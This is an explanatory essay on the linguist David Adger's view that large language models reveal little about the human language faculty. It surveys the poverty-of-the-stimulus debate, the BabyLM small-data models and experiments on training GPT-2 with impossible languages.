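# David Adger on why large language models say little about the human language faculty

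## What does David Adger claim about language and about machines that use it?

David Adger is a Scottish linguist who studies syntax, the way words combine into phrases and sentences. He thinks machines could use language as well as people do, or better, but work quite differently. If he is right, the fluency of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is weak evidence about the human mind and doesn't show how children acquire a grammar or what they bring to the task. Some other researchers think LLMs have already refuted the school of linguistics he belongs to.

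Adger studied linguistics and artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, where he received his doctorate in 1994. He has taught at Queen Mary University of London since 2002 and was president of the Linguistics Association of Great Britain from 2015 to 2020. He wrote a widely used textbook, *Core Syntax* (2003), and has invented languages for television. His Queen Mary profile, *Professor David Adger*, lists work with native speakers of many languages, searches of electronic text collections and experiments with artificial languages. *Language Unlimited* (2019), his book for general readers, has a chapter on machines such as Amazon's Alexa.

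### Grammar as something in the mind

Adger works in generative grammar, the research programme that Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s to describe the mental system by which people build and understand an unlimited number of sentences. *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (2024) restates Chomsky's early definition of a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and none of the ungrammatical ones. English has no longest sentence, so nobody can have learned it as a list. Speakers must have something finite in their heads that produces the sentences. The language faculty is generative linguists' name for the part of the mind that makes it possible to acquire and use such a system.

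Chomsky opposed statistical accounts of language from the start of his programme. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, retell his 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense, yet any English speaker hears that it is a sentence and that the same words in reverse are not. Presumably nobody had ever uttered either string, so Chomsky argued that a statistical model would have to reject both as equally remote from English. Adger thinks this argument succeeded as psychology. In *The best books on Linguistics*, an interview for the website Five Books from about 2019, he told Roell that no one now believes people get from each word to the next by frequency, and that Chomsky "basically won that battle".

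What people have instead, on Adger's account, is hierarchical structure: they group words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. He explained how in Nautilus' *This Simple Structure Unites All Human Languages* (2019), an article adapted from his book. The grouping comes from an operation that Chomsky proposed in the early 1990s and named Merge. Merge takes two pieces of language and makes a new piece out of them. From *drink* and *wine* it makes [drink wine], and from *I* and that phrase it makes the whole sentence:

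[I [drink wine]]

The brackets show which words belong together but don't specify their order. Words have to be spoken in some order, and that order differs between languages. Japanese has [watashiwa [waino nomu]], literally "I wine drink", and Malagasy has [[misotro divay] aho], "drink wine I". In both, as in English, the verb and its object form a unit that excludes the subject.

Scottish Gaelic looks like a counterexample because the subject comes between the verb and its object, as in *Ghlac balach iasg* (word for word "caught boy fish"), which means "a boy caught a fish". Adger answers that Merge can reuse a piece it has already placed. The verb combines with its object, the result combines with the subject, and then the verb joins the structure again at the top, where Gaelic speakers pronounce it. This keeps the underlying structure the same in every language, but it also means that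 word order alone can't confirm or refute the claim, so linguists have to look for the hidden grouping by other means.

Because Merge works on its own output, it has no stopping point. Adger's book illustrates this with "Arnie's sister's neighbor's friend's cat's tail's tip's color's brightness", which he considers perfectly grammatical. Trotzke (2021), who reviewed the book for the journal *Language*, doubted that lay readers would agree, and cited some forty years of psycholinguistic research in which people did not accept heavily nested structures. Generative linguists answer such objections by distinguishing competence, the knowledge of a grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge. On this view, the grammar allows the long phrase, but limited memory makes it hard to process. The distinction is reasonable, since a person who slips in mental arithmetic may still know how to add,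 but it also lets theorists discount behaviour that doesn't fit their theory, which is one reason critics distrust it. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) list the distinction among the facts about language that they consider inconsistent with neural networks, since engineers build those networks from performance, in the form of what people have said and written.

Universal grammar is the inborn structure that, according to generative linguists, limits which grammars a child can acquire. In a 2019 interview with Nautilus, Adger defined it loosely as whatever humans have and other animals lack that allows us to have language. Some of his colleagues think it is rich and others think it is empty; he called it "fairly empty but there's still some stuff in there". He hesitated over the word "innate" because a human brain is full of innate things, but he claims that some of them are specific to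 language. One of his reasons is that many languages mark on the verb whether the speaker has good evidence for a statement, yet linguists know of no language whose verbs mark whether a situation is dangerous, though that would seem more useful.

He finds more direct support in the work of the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow, who has spent decades studying deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign. The parents point at a cup or make a gesture for one but, according to her data, do not combine the two. The children do combine them, much as an English speaker combines "that" with "cup". Adger told Roell that the pattern fits the idea of a capacity common to all humans, but he warned against drawing too strong a conclusion.

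Adger sees language as a separate capacity, not as a product of greater general intelligence. He writes in the book, "It's not a matter of more oomph, it's a matter of different oomph." Trotzke thought lay readers should have been warned that most people who study language evolution do not share this view.

### How engineers train a large language model

An LLM is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic training consists of predicting the next word, as Mandal and Sengupta (2026) explain for general readers in *Beyond Big Data*. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word piece that might follow. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the one that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the penalty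 is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the procedure over more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. To write, the trained network picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Companies train chatbots further on example answers and on ratings of their replies, but nobody writes in a rule about subjects or verbs at any stage.

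Linguists care about that absence because it bears on whether grammar is inborn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language*, LLMs have no knowledge or bias specific to language before training and behave much like competent adult speakers after it. If so, such behaviour does not require inborn grammar. Piantadosi (2024) takes this argument furthest, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*.

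### The Serious Science talk

Adger's most direct statement about machines is *Language and Artificial Intelligence*, a short talk for a general audience on the website Serious Science. The site gives no date, but he probably spoke around 2019 or 2020, and in any case before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He says an episode with Facebook chatbots, which made headlines in 2017, happened "a few years ago", and he presents long short-term memory networks as the most sophisticated systems available. Transformers, the type of network inside today's LLMs, have since replaced them.

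Adger starts with the Facebook episode, in which researchers trained two chatbots to bargain over things like balls and boxes, using records of people doing the same. When the chatbots bargained with each other, their messages turned into strings that hardly looked like English, although the bargaining went on. The press wrote of machines creating their own language, but Adger explains that the researchers had trained the chatbots to win and had not really required them to keep to English. The episode leads him to ask whether machines could become as good at language as we are, and whether they would do it in the same way. He answers that they could get "as good as us or better (whatever that means)", but by a quite different route.

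Adger supports this with a history of the field. Around 1970 Terry Winograd built SHRDLU, a program that took typed instructions about a small world of coloured blocks. Winograd turned what he knew of English grammar into computer rules and linked them to the meanings of words in that world, so that a user could ask for the blue block on the red block and get it. The approach did not scale up, because people also talk about absent and imaginary things, and no one can predict what will come up next. Engineers tried to solve this with treebanks, large collections of sentences that linguistics students had analysed by hand. One program extracted rules from the collection, and another used those rules to interpret new sentences. Adger says that treebanks are still useful, but that the systems stayed fragile for the same reason.

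Neural networks took over because engineers don't have to write rules for them. Engineers supply data and the output they want, and the network adjusts itself until it produces that output from the data. Adger described this process to Roell with the Scots word "shoogle", which means to shake about. The voice assistants of the time handled sound well using this method, but they handled grammar badly. They mostly picked out keywords and guessed the most likely request, a strategy that Adger says people sometimes call "semantic soup".

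Newer systems also used the likelihood of one word following another. Adger gives the example "the cat sat on the…", which most people complete with "mat". "Cloud" is less usual, "independence" very odd, and a second "the" almost unheard of. Yet he insists that all four are English sentences, since one can imagine a big book with words printed on it and a cat sitting on the "the". Likelihood is therefore a good guide to grammar but not the same thing, which was Chomsky's point in 1957. It still applies to LLMs. Futrell and Mahowald, who are far friendlier to language models than Adger is, report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability about 64 times that of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the grammatical sentence has rarer words. They conclude that anyone looking for grammar in a model has to hold factors such as word rarity constant, not that the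 grammar is missing.

In the last step of the talk, Adger discusses networks with a memory for earlier words, which can even pick the right verb in "the foxes in my greenhouse are jumping around". He grants that this looks incredible, but cites experiments by the computational linguist Tal Linzen in which networks and people made different kinds of mistakes. He concludes that what goes on "deep down" differs even where outward behaviour is very similar.

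The history from SHRDLU onward shows that engineers stopped writing grammars into their machines, but it doesn't rule out that a grammar forms inside a network during training. To argue that none does, Adger relies on the cited comparison of errors, which researchers made with networks much smaller than today's and of a different design.

### What he has said about machines elsewhere

Adger made other statements in the same few years, some of them bolder than the talk. In the 2019 article for Nautilus, he wrote that AI systems based on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, treat sequences of words "as sequences, not as hierarchies", as bonobos and chimpanzees do. The accompanying interview quotes him as saying that humans have a "mental technology that neither animals nor computers have", the capacity to combine bits of language into larger meanings. According to the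 publisher's description in the catalogue of Japan's National Diet Library, *Language Unlimited* shows that the systems behind Alexa and Siri understand language "in a very un-human way".

He also told Roell that virtually everything people say is novel, and that machines do not use language creatively in this way. The claim about machines is no longer true of their output, because chatbots now constantly produce new sentences. His own forecast that machines might equal us has proved much more accurate. He can still maintain the claim about mechanism, as he put it to Nautilus, that machines may produce new sentences without building them as we do.

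There is little record of what Adger has said about LLMs since 2022, so any account of his view of them extends what he said about earlier systems. Such an account needs to separate his arguments from those that other generative linguists have since made against LLMs.

Adger himself argues that people could not learn language without some structure specific to it. He told Roell that there are no aspects of general intelligence we can use to learn language, because language is "too sub-specialized". His short 2020 paper *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalization* was a reply to the psychologist Ben Ambridge, who holds that children generalise by analogy from stored examples. In a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ambridge now names Adger among those who dismissed such accounts, and calls LLMs an "existence proof" that a learner can acquire grammar without starting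 from abstract rules and categories. Adger had already conceded part of this by forecasting that a general-purpose network would use language as well as we do. He therefore cannot claim that fluent language requires universal grammar, though he can still claim that a human child requires it, given a child's mind and experience.

The argument then depends largely on the difference in experience, and Adger says little about it. He mentions in the talk that voice assistants search the whole Internet for likely meanings, and he notes in his book that millions of words of recorded parental speech contain nothing like the phrase about Arnie's sister's neighbor. He does not compare the two quantities. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) write in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that humans acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than LLMs.

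A chapter of Adger's book discusses how human learners struggle with "impossible" languages, invented ones whose rules no human language follows. Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong, rather than Adger, argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) that LLMs learn such languages as readily as human ones and so cannot be models of the language faculty.

Adger comes closest to saying that machines do not test generative theory at all when he separates outward behaviour from what goes on deep down. Simonsen (2026) makes the same distinction in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* by comparing birds and airplanes, which both fly but by different means. Gillian Ramchand, an Oxford linguist who has written several papers on syntax with Adger, explicitly defends the theory against LLMs. Ramchand (2025) argues in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we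 know it?* that the success of LLMs does not undermine the core beliefs of generative grammar. Adger's own position is more open to challenge, because he wrote in 2019 that deep-learning systems treat words as sequences and not as hierarchies. Evidence that an LLM groups words into phrases would count against that claim, whatever it meant for generative theory.

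## Does learning from huge amounts of text show that children need no innate grammar?

The difference in experience between children and machines matters because of an argument that generative linguists have made since the 1960s, called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They argue that children hear too little language to work out the grammar they end up with, so part of it must be innate.

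### The argument from children's questions

English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that speakers move the first "is", a rule that needs only the order of the words, or that they move the "is" of the main clause, which requires grouping the words into phrases. Both rules give the same question until the subject contains a relative clause with its own "is", as in "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" then gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while moving the main one gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

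Children rarely hear sentences that would decide between the rules. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of those adults say to children, and they found about 0.2% in their own mixture of speech and simple texts. Yet children learn the right rule. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged three to four and a half got 38% of such questions right, and older children, up to almost six, got 80%.

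An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Every learner has one, since without it a learner could only repeat what it had already met. The dispute is over what kind of bias children have. Generative linguists say some of it is specific to language, while their opponents say general ways of learning are enough. The opponents also doubt that children's input is as poor as generative linguists claim. Even if only one sentence in a thousand helped a child choose the right generalisation, a child who heard a million sentences could hear about a thousand helpful ones.

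### Piantadosi's case against innateness

Piantadosi thinks LLMs essentially settle the question, because they acquired patterns that generative linguists had attributed to innate principles, such as limits on what a pronoun can refer to. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it moved the correct "is" to the front. He concludes that a learner can discover hierarchical structure from text and doesn't need to start with it.

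Piantadosi's explanation also covers sentences that nobody says. Linguists have asked why children never try "The dog is believed is hungry", given that no one tells them it is wrong. He answers that the best theory of the sentences in a model's training text excludes it. With enough text, the absence of a pattern becomes evidence against it, because a network that reserved probability for such strings would have less left for the sentences that occur, and would be penalized more in training.

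The accordion example proves little by itself. Linguists have discussed sentences of this type for decades, and Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, point out that the training text of large models may well include linguistics textbooks with the crucial examples. But later, more systematic tests support Piantadosi. For each of nine constructions, three of them questions with a relative clause, Yang and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of sentences, each with a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical counterpart. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored above 90% on all nine.

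### How much more text a model gets

Kodner and colleagues give the fullest reply. They write that most children know fewer than a thousand words at about age three, yet already produce sentences that largely follow the grammar of their community. Children learn this from at most about ten million words a year. Kodner and colleagues argue that a model that needs thousands of times as much input has solved a different problem, and so doesn't explain how children learn.

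Wilcox and colleagues put children's intake lower, at 3 to 7 million words a year, or up to 100 million by the age of twelve. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on as many as 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The ratio is

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000.

At the higher estimate of ten million words a year, a child has heard 130 million words by age thirteen, and Llama 3's training data is still about 115,000 times larger. A person hearing seven million words a year would need about two million years to hear that much. The true gap is somewhat smaller, since many tokens are only parts of words and 17% of the training data was computer code, but these corrections hardly change the comparison. Piantadosi concedes that models get at least a few thousand times as much language as a child. That fits GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, but Llama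 3 was trained on fifty times as many.

How much this weakens Piantadosi's argument depends on which claim he is attacking. Some linguists have held that no amount of data could be enough without innate grammar. Piantadosi cites a syntax textbook that claims to prove that parts of syntax must be innate because nobody can learn an infinite, productive system. LLMs are strong evidence against that claim. A more modest claim is that the data a child gets are not enough without innate grammar, and the success of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens shows very little about that. Wilcox and colleagues, who are sympathetic to neural networks as models of learning, say that any such test must at least train the network on no more examples of a construction than a person typically encounters.

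Piantadosi predicted that models could meet this condition too, learning from small amounts of data "with small architectural tweaks". Kodner and colleagues doubted it, partly because the companies with the most money had no reason to try. Academic researchers have tried, though, and their results are the best evidence on whether children need innate grammar.

### Models trained on child-sized input

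The main effort is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. The organisers supply a collection that includes conversations with children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text. The first year's winner went through its material hundreds of times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports a new cap on total exposure of about ten passes over the full allowance. Children hear each sentence once, although they may go over some sentences in memory.

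The contest's main test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the best entries from the first three years. A design called GPT-BERT scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled judgements reach 96%. Charpentier and colleagues found that some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Llama with 70 billion weights.

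This result seems to support Piantadosi, since it suggests that ordinary grammar can be learned from a small fraction of the text that companies use. But Kodner and colleagues had already found a flaw in BLiMP, the grammar benchmark. In two thirds of its items on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb, and in the rest the verb always agrees with the first noun. A model could therefore get all of these items right using a rule about word order alone.

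Progress has also been uneven. In 2025 no new entry in the 100-million-word category beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, on the overall average, although the 10-million-word category did improve. Defenders of the small models could say that children have advantages besides their grammar, such as seeing what people talk about and getting answers. The organisers have tested both ideas, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model with access to images beat their own baselines, and none that learned from a larger model's feedback beat the best text-only entries. Images and model feedback are crude substitutes for a child's surroundings, so these results don't rule the explanation out. The organisers planned a fourth round for October 2026, with Dutch and Chinese as well as English.

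Yang and colleagues tested the constructions that linguists have actually based the poverty argument on. They trained small transformers on mixtures of speech and simple writing that resemble what children hear and have read to them. They tested questions, reflexives (such as who "herself" can refer to in "The boy said the girl likes herself"), and islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot come from. For example, "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is impossible because "who" comes from inside the phrase "after seeing". The table gives the models' percentage of correct answers alongside children's results from earlier experiments.

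| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million words | GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a relative clause | 55.0 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 38 (ages 3–4½) | 80 (ages 4½–6) |
| Reflexives | 53.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 57.5 (ages 4–4½) | 89.4 (ages 6–6½) |
| Islands | 67.9 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 55.3 (ages 3–4) | 92.5 (ages 4–5) |

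The children had to produce sentences, answer questions or act sentences out, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the models', and the island figures for children cover only one type of island. The top row shows results for the example that generative linguists have used for half a century. On this example, a transformer trained on as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard does no better than chance. GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on far more text, does much better, and GPT-5.4 makes almost no errors. For this construction, the amount of text matters a great deal. Bazin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which networks trained only on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the hierarchical rule for questions.

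Yang and colleagues nevertheless see their results as a challenge to the poverty argument. They removed from the training text every sentence that could directly teach the right rule for questions or reflexives, and the transformers still scored above chance on all the constructions at 10 million words. For reflexives, at 50 million words, the models without direct examples scored 65.1% and those with them 62.1%. This suggests that a network can learn something about a rare construction from more common ones. The results for questions suggest very little, because a model can score reliably above chance and still be far from knowing the rule. Without direct examples, the models scored 55.7% on questions at 10 million words and 53.8% at 50 million.

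Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor confirm the poverty of the stimulus, the claim that a child's data are insufficient for a learner without innate grammar. That seems right. The claim has survived these tests, but they cover a few kinds of network over a few years, and a better design might still succeed.

### Sentences with fillers and gaps

The same uncertainty affects a dispute over questions that begin with words like "what". In "What did the girl like?", linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "like" the gap. The two can be far apart, but structures called islands limit where the gap can go. English-speaking children respect some of these limits by about age three without being taught them.

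Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested whether neural networks learn the limits from text. They measured the probability a network assigns to each word. If the network links fillers to gaps, a filler early in the sentence should make a missing object later on more probable, and this effect should disappear inside an island. Yang and colleagues describe the results of this line of work as largely positive, since models trained on ordinary, large datasets reproduce many island effects. Piantadosi relies on the same research when he says that the models capture almost all the key phenomena.

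Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied with sentences in which the usual limits don't hold. "What did you file the report without reading?" is bad because the gap after "reading" is inside an island. "What did you file without reading?" is fine because a second gap, after "file", makes the one in the island acceptable. Linguists call the gap in the island parasitic. A related pattern requires a gap in both halves of a coordination, as in "Which book did Kim buy and Lee read?" Lan and his colleagues compared the probabilities that networks gave to good and bad versions of such sentences. Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on roughly ten million words of conversation with children hardly did better than the 50% expected by chance. According to Yang and colleagues, networks with much larger training sets also showed no sensitivity to these exceptions.

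These findings are compatible, because a network could learn that gaps rarely occur after words like "without" and pass the island tests without learning the more abstract rule that also allows the exceptions. Adult English speakers accept the exceptions even though they are very rare in speech, so the exceptions test the poverty argument better than the islands do. The results also depend on how the tests are scored. Yang and colleagues' transformers scored 81.5% on islands after training on 100 million words, but Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models with similar training failed on two types of island under stricter evaluation. The negative results on parasitic gaps are for models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5.4's high scores don't overturn those results, because the nine constructions in that test do not include parasitic gaps.

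### Whether language models are blank slates

Kodner and colleagues reject an assumption behind the argument so far, that a neural network starts with no preference for grammars like ours. They argue that not knowing about a network's biases doesn't mean it has none. They cite an experiment that trained several kinds of network on a small set of examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a rule about word order. Transformers learned the hierarchical rule, while some older designs learned the word-order rule. The examples were the same, so the difference came from the networks.

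Piantadosi cites a proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that an ideal learner could identify any computable language from examples of correct sentences alone. Kodner and colleagues reply that this learner performs calculations that no computer can carry out, and that Chater and Vitányi left open how quickly a real one could learn. Research on learning in general shows that a learner needs more data or computation when it must be ready for a wider range of languages. A child who learns quickly must therefore start with a restricted range. This is hard to dispute, but Kodner and colleagues also suggest that any such restriction amounts to some form of universal grammar. The mathematics does not show that the restriction is specific to language. A preference for nested groupings, for instance, might also help a child to plan actions or recognise objects.

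Chemla, who co-wrote the work on parasitic gaps, gives another reason to doubt that LLMs are blank slates. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), he and the philosopher Ryan Nefdt point out that before training adjusts a modern LLM's weights, engineers have already tried many designs and kept the ones that handled language best. They compare this process to natural selection. If the winning design learns English, that does not show that an unprepared learner could. Chemla and Nefdt argue that to show this, researchers would have to draw learners at random from those without any special bias for language, and they know of no attempt to do so.

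Chemla and Nefdt's argument weakens the case against innateness, though perhaps less than they suggest. Engineers now use transformers for images and sound as well as text, so they may have selected for an ability to find patterns of many kinds. Chemla and Nefdt answer that a large network could contain separate parts for separate tasks, and that outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did. Their argument also counts against Kodner and colleagues. If engineers have selected LLMs for goals and conditions unlike a child's, then the models' need for enormous amounts of text is weak evidence of what a child would need without universal grammar.

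A more direct approach is to build a bias into a network and see whether it learns more like a child. Yang and colleagues tried three biases, training each network on 10 million words. They trained one network on strings of matching brackets before training it on English, made another give more weight to nearby words at first, to mimic a child's short memory, and guided a third with an analysis of which words in each sentence depend on which. The guided network did best on general tests of grammar and improved on questions and reflexives, but it gained nothing on islands. Combining the brackets with the short memory did help with islands. None of the biases consistently closed the gap with children. If universal grammar is as sparse as Adger thinks, a small amount of the right structure should help a lot. The biases in these experiments helped with some constructions, including the famous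 questions, but the researchers tried only one version of each, and nobody has yet found a bias that works for all these constructions.

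## Can language models learn languages that people cannot?

A learner's inductive bias also affects what it fails to learn. If children succeed because they expect grammars of a certain kind, they should struggle with other kinds, and a network with the same bias should struggle with the same ones. Linguists test this with impossible languages, whose rules no child could acquire as a native language, according to the generative view.

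Take the sentence "She feeds the small grey cat early every morning". One impossible language reverses the words:

Morning every early cat grey small the feeds she.

Another removes the ending of the verb and puts a marker, here S for singular, exactly four words after it:

She feed the small grey cat S early every morning.

The linguist Tim Hunter says in Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* that such a rule doesn't seem complicated, but that no human language seems to have one. The rule places the marker by counting and ignores phrases, so in "She feed the cat in the S garden" the marker splits the phrase "the garden". Reversal is a less clear case because it keeps the words of each phrase together, and "cat grey small the" is still a unit. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) say in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* that reversal instead violates universal principles,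 such as those that govern what a pronoun can refer to.

The argument against LLMs starts from the claim that children can acquire only some of the languages one could invent, because the language faculty limits them. A network that learns the other languages just as easily doesn't have this limit, so on this argument it cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", a passage that Bowers and Mitchell (2025) quote with approval in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. But if a network with no built-in grammar did learn possible languages more easily than impossible ones, generative linguists would lose one of their reasons for thinking that the limit is innate and specific to language.

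### What people do with invented languages

Adger's own experiments on this question involve human learners. In *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency*, Culbertson and Adger (2014) taught English speakers an invented language in which adjectives and numbers follow the noun. In an example from George Mason University, learners were given phrases like "hat blue" and "shoes two" and then had to guess how to say "two blue shoes", without having been taught whether the adjective or the number comes first.

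"Shoes two blue" keeps "two" before "blue", the order that English speakers hear all the time. "Shoes blue two" gives up that order but keeps the grouping, in which the colour combines with the noun first and the number then applies to the blue shoes:

[two [blue shoes]] → [[shoes blue] two]

A learner who relied on how often word sequences occur in English should choose "shoes two blue". Culbertson and Adger report that their learners instead "overwhelmingly" favoured the grouping.

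English speakers might prefer this grouping only because English has it. To test this, Adger and his colleagues studied speakers of Kîîtharaka, a Kenyan language that puts the number next to the noun, as in the equivalent of "houses three red". Culbertson, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Universal Language Structure From Speakers Whose Language Violates It, 2017-2022*, describe this order as much rarer than the English one or its mirror image. If people just carried over the habits of their own language, Kîîtharaka speakers should not share the English speakers' preference. Martin, Adger and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Cognitive Bias in Word Order*, tested adults who spoke only Kîîtharaka and found that they did share it.

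*Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Structure and Meaning on Linear Order* acknowledges that the original task may have encouraged learners to use a conscious strategy, such as reciting "two blue shoes" backwards to get "shoes blue two", which gives the same answers without any grouping. In one retest with a more natural task, learners still clearly preferred "mug red this" to "mug this red", but had no preference between "mugs red two" and "mugs two red". The evidence is therefore better for words like "this" than for numbers.

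At most, this is evidence of a preference, which is much weaker than an impossibility. Children in Kenya learn Kîîtharaka, which uses the order that the experiments show people disfavour. Other orders may be better candidates for impossibility. Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) know of no language that systematically uses the equivalent of "blue two these vases". But a missing order could also be an accident of history or the result of a mild preference whose effects built up over many generations. The preference also need not come from a language faculty. Culbertson and Adger describe it as a preference for utterances that mirror the structure of their meaning, and attribute it in general terms to the human cognitive system.

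Brain imaging offers more direct evidence about counting rules. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong cite experiments, including two of the best known, from 2002 and 2003, that contrasted rules about phrases with impossible rules about word positions. Activity fell in a network that includes Broca's area, a brain region important for speech and grammar, only when people dealt with the impossible rules. However, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that participants in the 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. So adults can learn at least some of these rules, perhaps as they would solve a puzzle. Nobody has tested whether a child could acquire one as part of a native language, because it would be unethical to raise a child on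 an impossible language.

### GPT-2 on altered English

When Chomsky and his co-authors made their claim about ChatGPT, they cited only one experiment, which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers had published in 2020. Mitchell and Bowers trained an older type of network on English and on three impossible languages made from it, then tested the networks' grammar. Quanta Magazine reports that the networks trained on impossible languages were nearly as accurate as the one trained on English.

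In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran the first large test with transformers. They altered the BabyLM texts in a dozen ways and trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each version. They measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per word or word piece. A perplexity of 20 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely words. The table shows the main alterations applied to the sentence about the cat. R is a marker that Kallini and colleagues inserted at a random point in the reversed languages and in the English text used for comparison.

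| Alteration | Example | Perplexity compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, different for every sentence | cat the every She early grey feeds morning small | Much higher, the worst of all |
| One fixed scramble for each sentence length | every She cat small morning feeds early the grey | Much higher |
| One fixed scramble within each group of three words | the She feeds cat small grey morning early every | Somewhat higher, and worse with groups of five or ten |
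| Everything after R reversed | She feeds the small R morning every early cat grey | Slightly higher |
| Whole sentence reversed | morning every early cat grey R small the feeds She | Slightly higher |
| Marker four words after the verb | She feed the small grey cat S early every morning | Almost the same |

Perplexity is a poor measure for the counting rule, because moving one marker leaves most of the other words as predictable as before. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the probability GPT-2 gave to the marker. GPT-2 predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb, and learned to predict it less well when it came four words later.

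They also compared how the networks tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. While a network processed a sentence with a singular subject, they replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the plural version and checked whether it predicted the plural marker. The replacement worked at much the same places in all the networks, whether the rule was natural or based on counting, although the network with the natural rule reached this state earlier in training. The brain scans, by contrast, suggest that people handle the two kinds of rule differently. The comparison is loose, but it supports the view of Bolhuis and his colleagues more than the perplexities do.

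Kallini and colleagues attribute GPT-2's bias towards English to information locality, the tendency for words to appear near other words that help predict them. A network trained to predict the next word benefits from this tendency, which scrambling destroys. This would explain why scrambles over larger groups of words were harder to learn.

The same explanation could account for the counting result, because GPT-2 may have done worse with a marker four words after the verb due to the distance and not the counting. Hunter has objected that Kallini and colleagues never compared impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases. He proposed testing the counting rule against a rule that is more like those of real languages but that he suspects would be harder for networks to learn. Human grammar often ignores distance, so a bias towards nearby words doesn't help with questions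 like the one about the barking dog, on which transformers trained on a child-sized amount of language did no better than chance.

### Why the experiments disagree

Bowers and Mitchell think the hard languages were hard for reasons that aren't specific to humans. A random order contains no pattern to learn. A different scramble for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once, which would be hard for any learner. They add that every learning method that does well on some data must do badly on other data, so we should expect failures. But success with even some impossible languages, they argue, shows that language models are not adequate models of human learning.

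Bowers and Mitchell are right about those two languages, but they describe the results too negatively. They write that Kallini and colleagues reported two languages that were harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the experiment, reply that all the variants were harder. The best evidence for that reply is the scrambles within groups of five or ten words, which the networks learned less well than English even though one fixed order applies to every sentence. For reversal and the marker, the gaps were small enough that Bowers and Mitchell's phrase for the remaining languages, "almost as easily", is fair.

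These small gaps don't appear consistently in other languages. Ziv and his co-authors trained GPT-2 on about 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and made six alterations to each. The real language had the lower perplexity on average in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In most cases the learning curves for the real and altered languages almost coincided. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing the whole sentence and swapping its first and third words each did so in only two.

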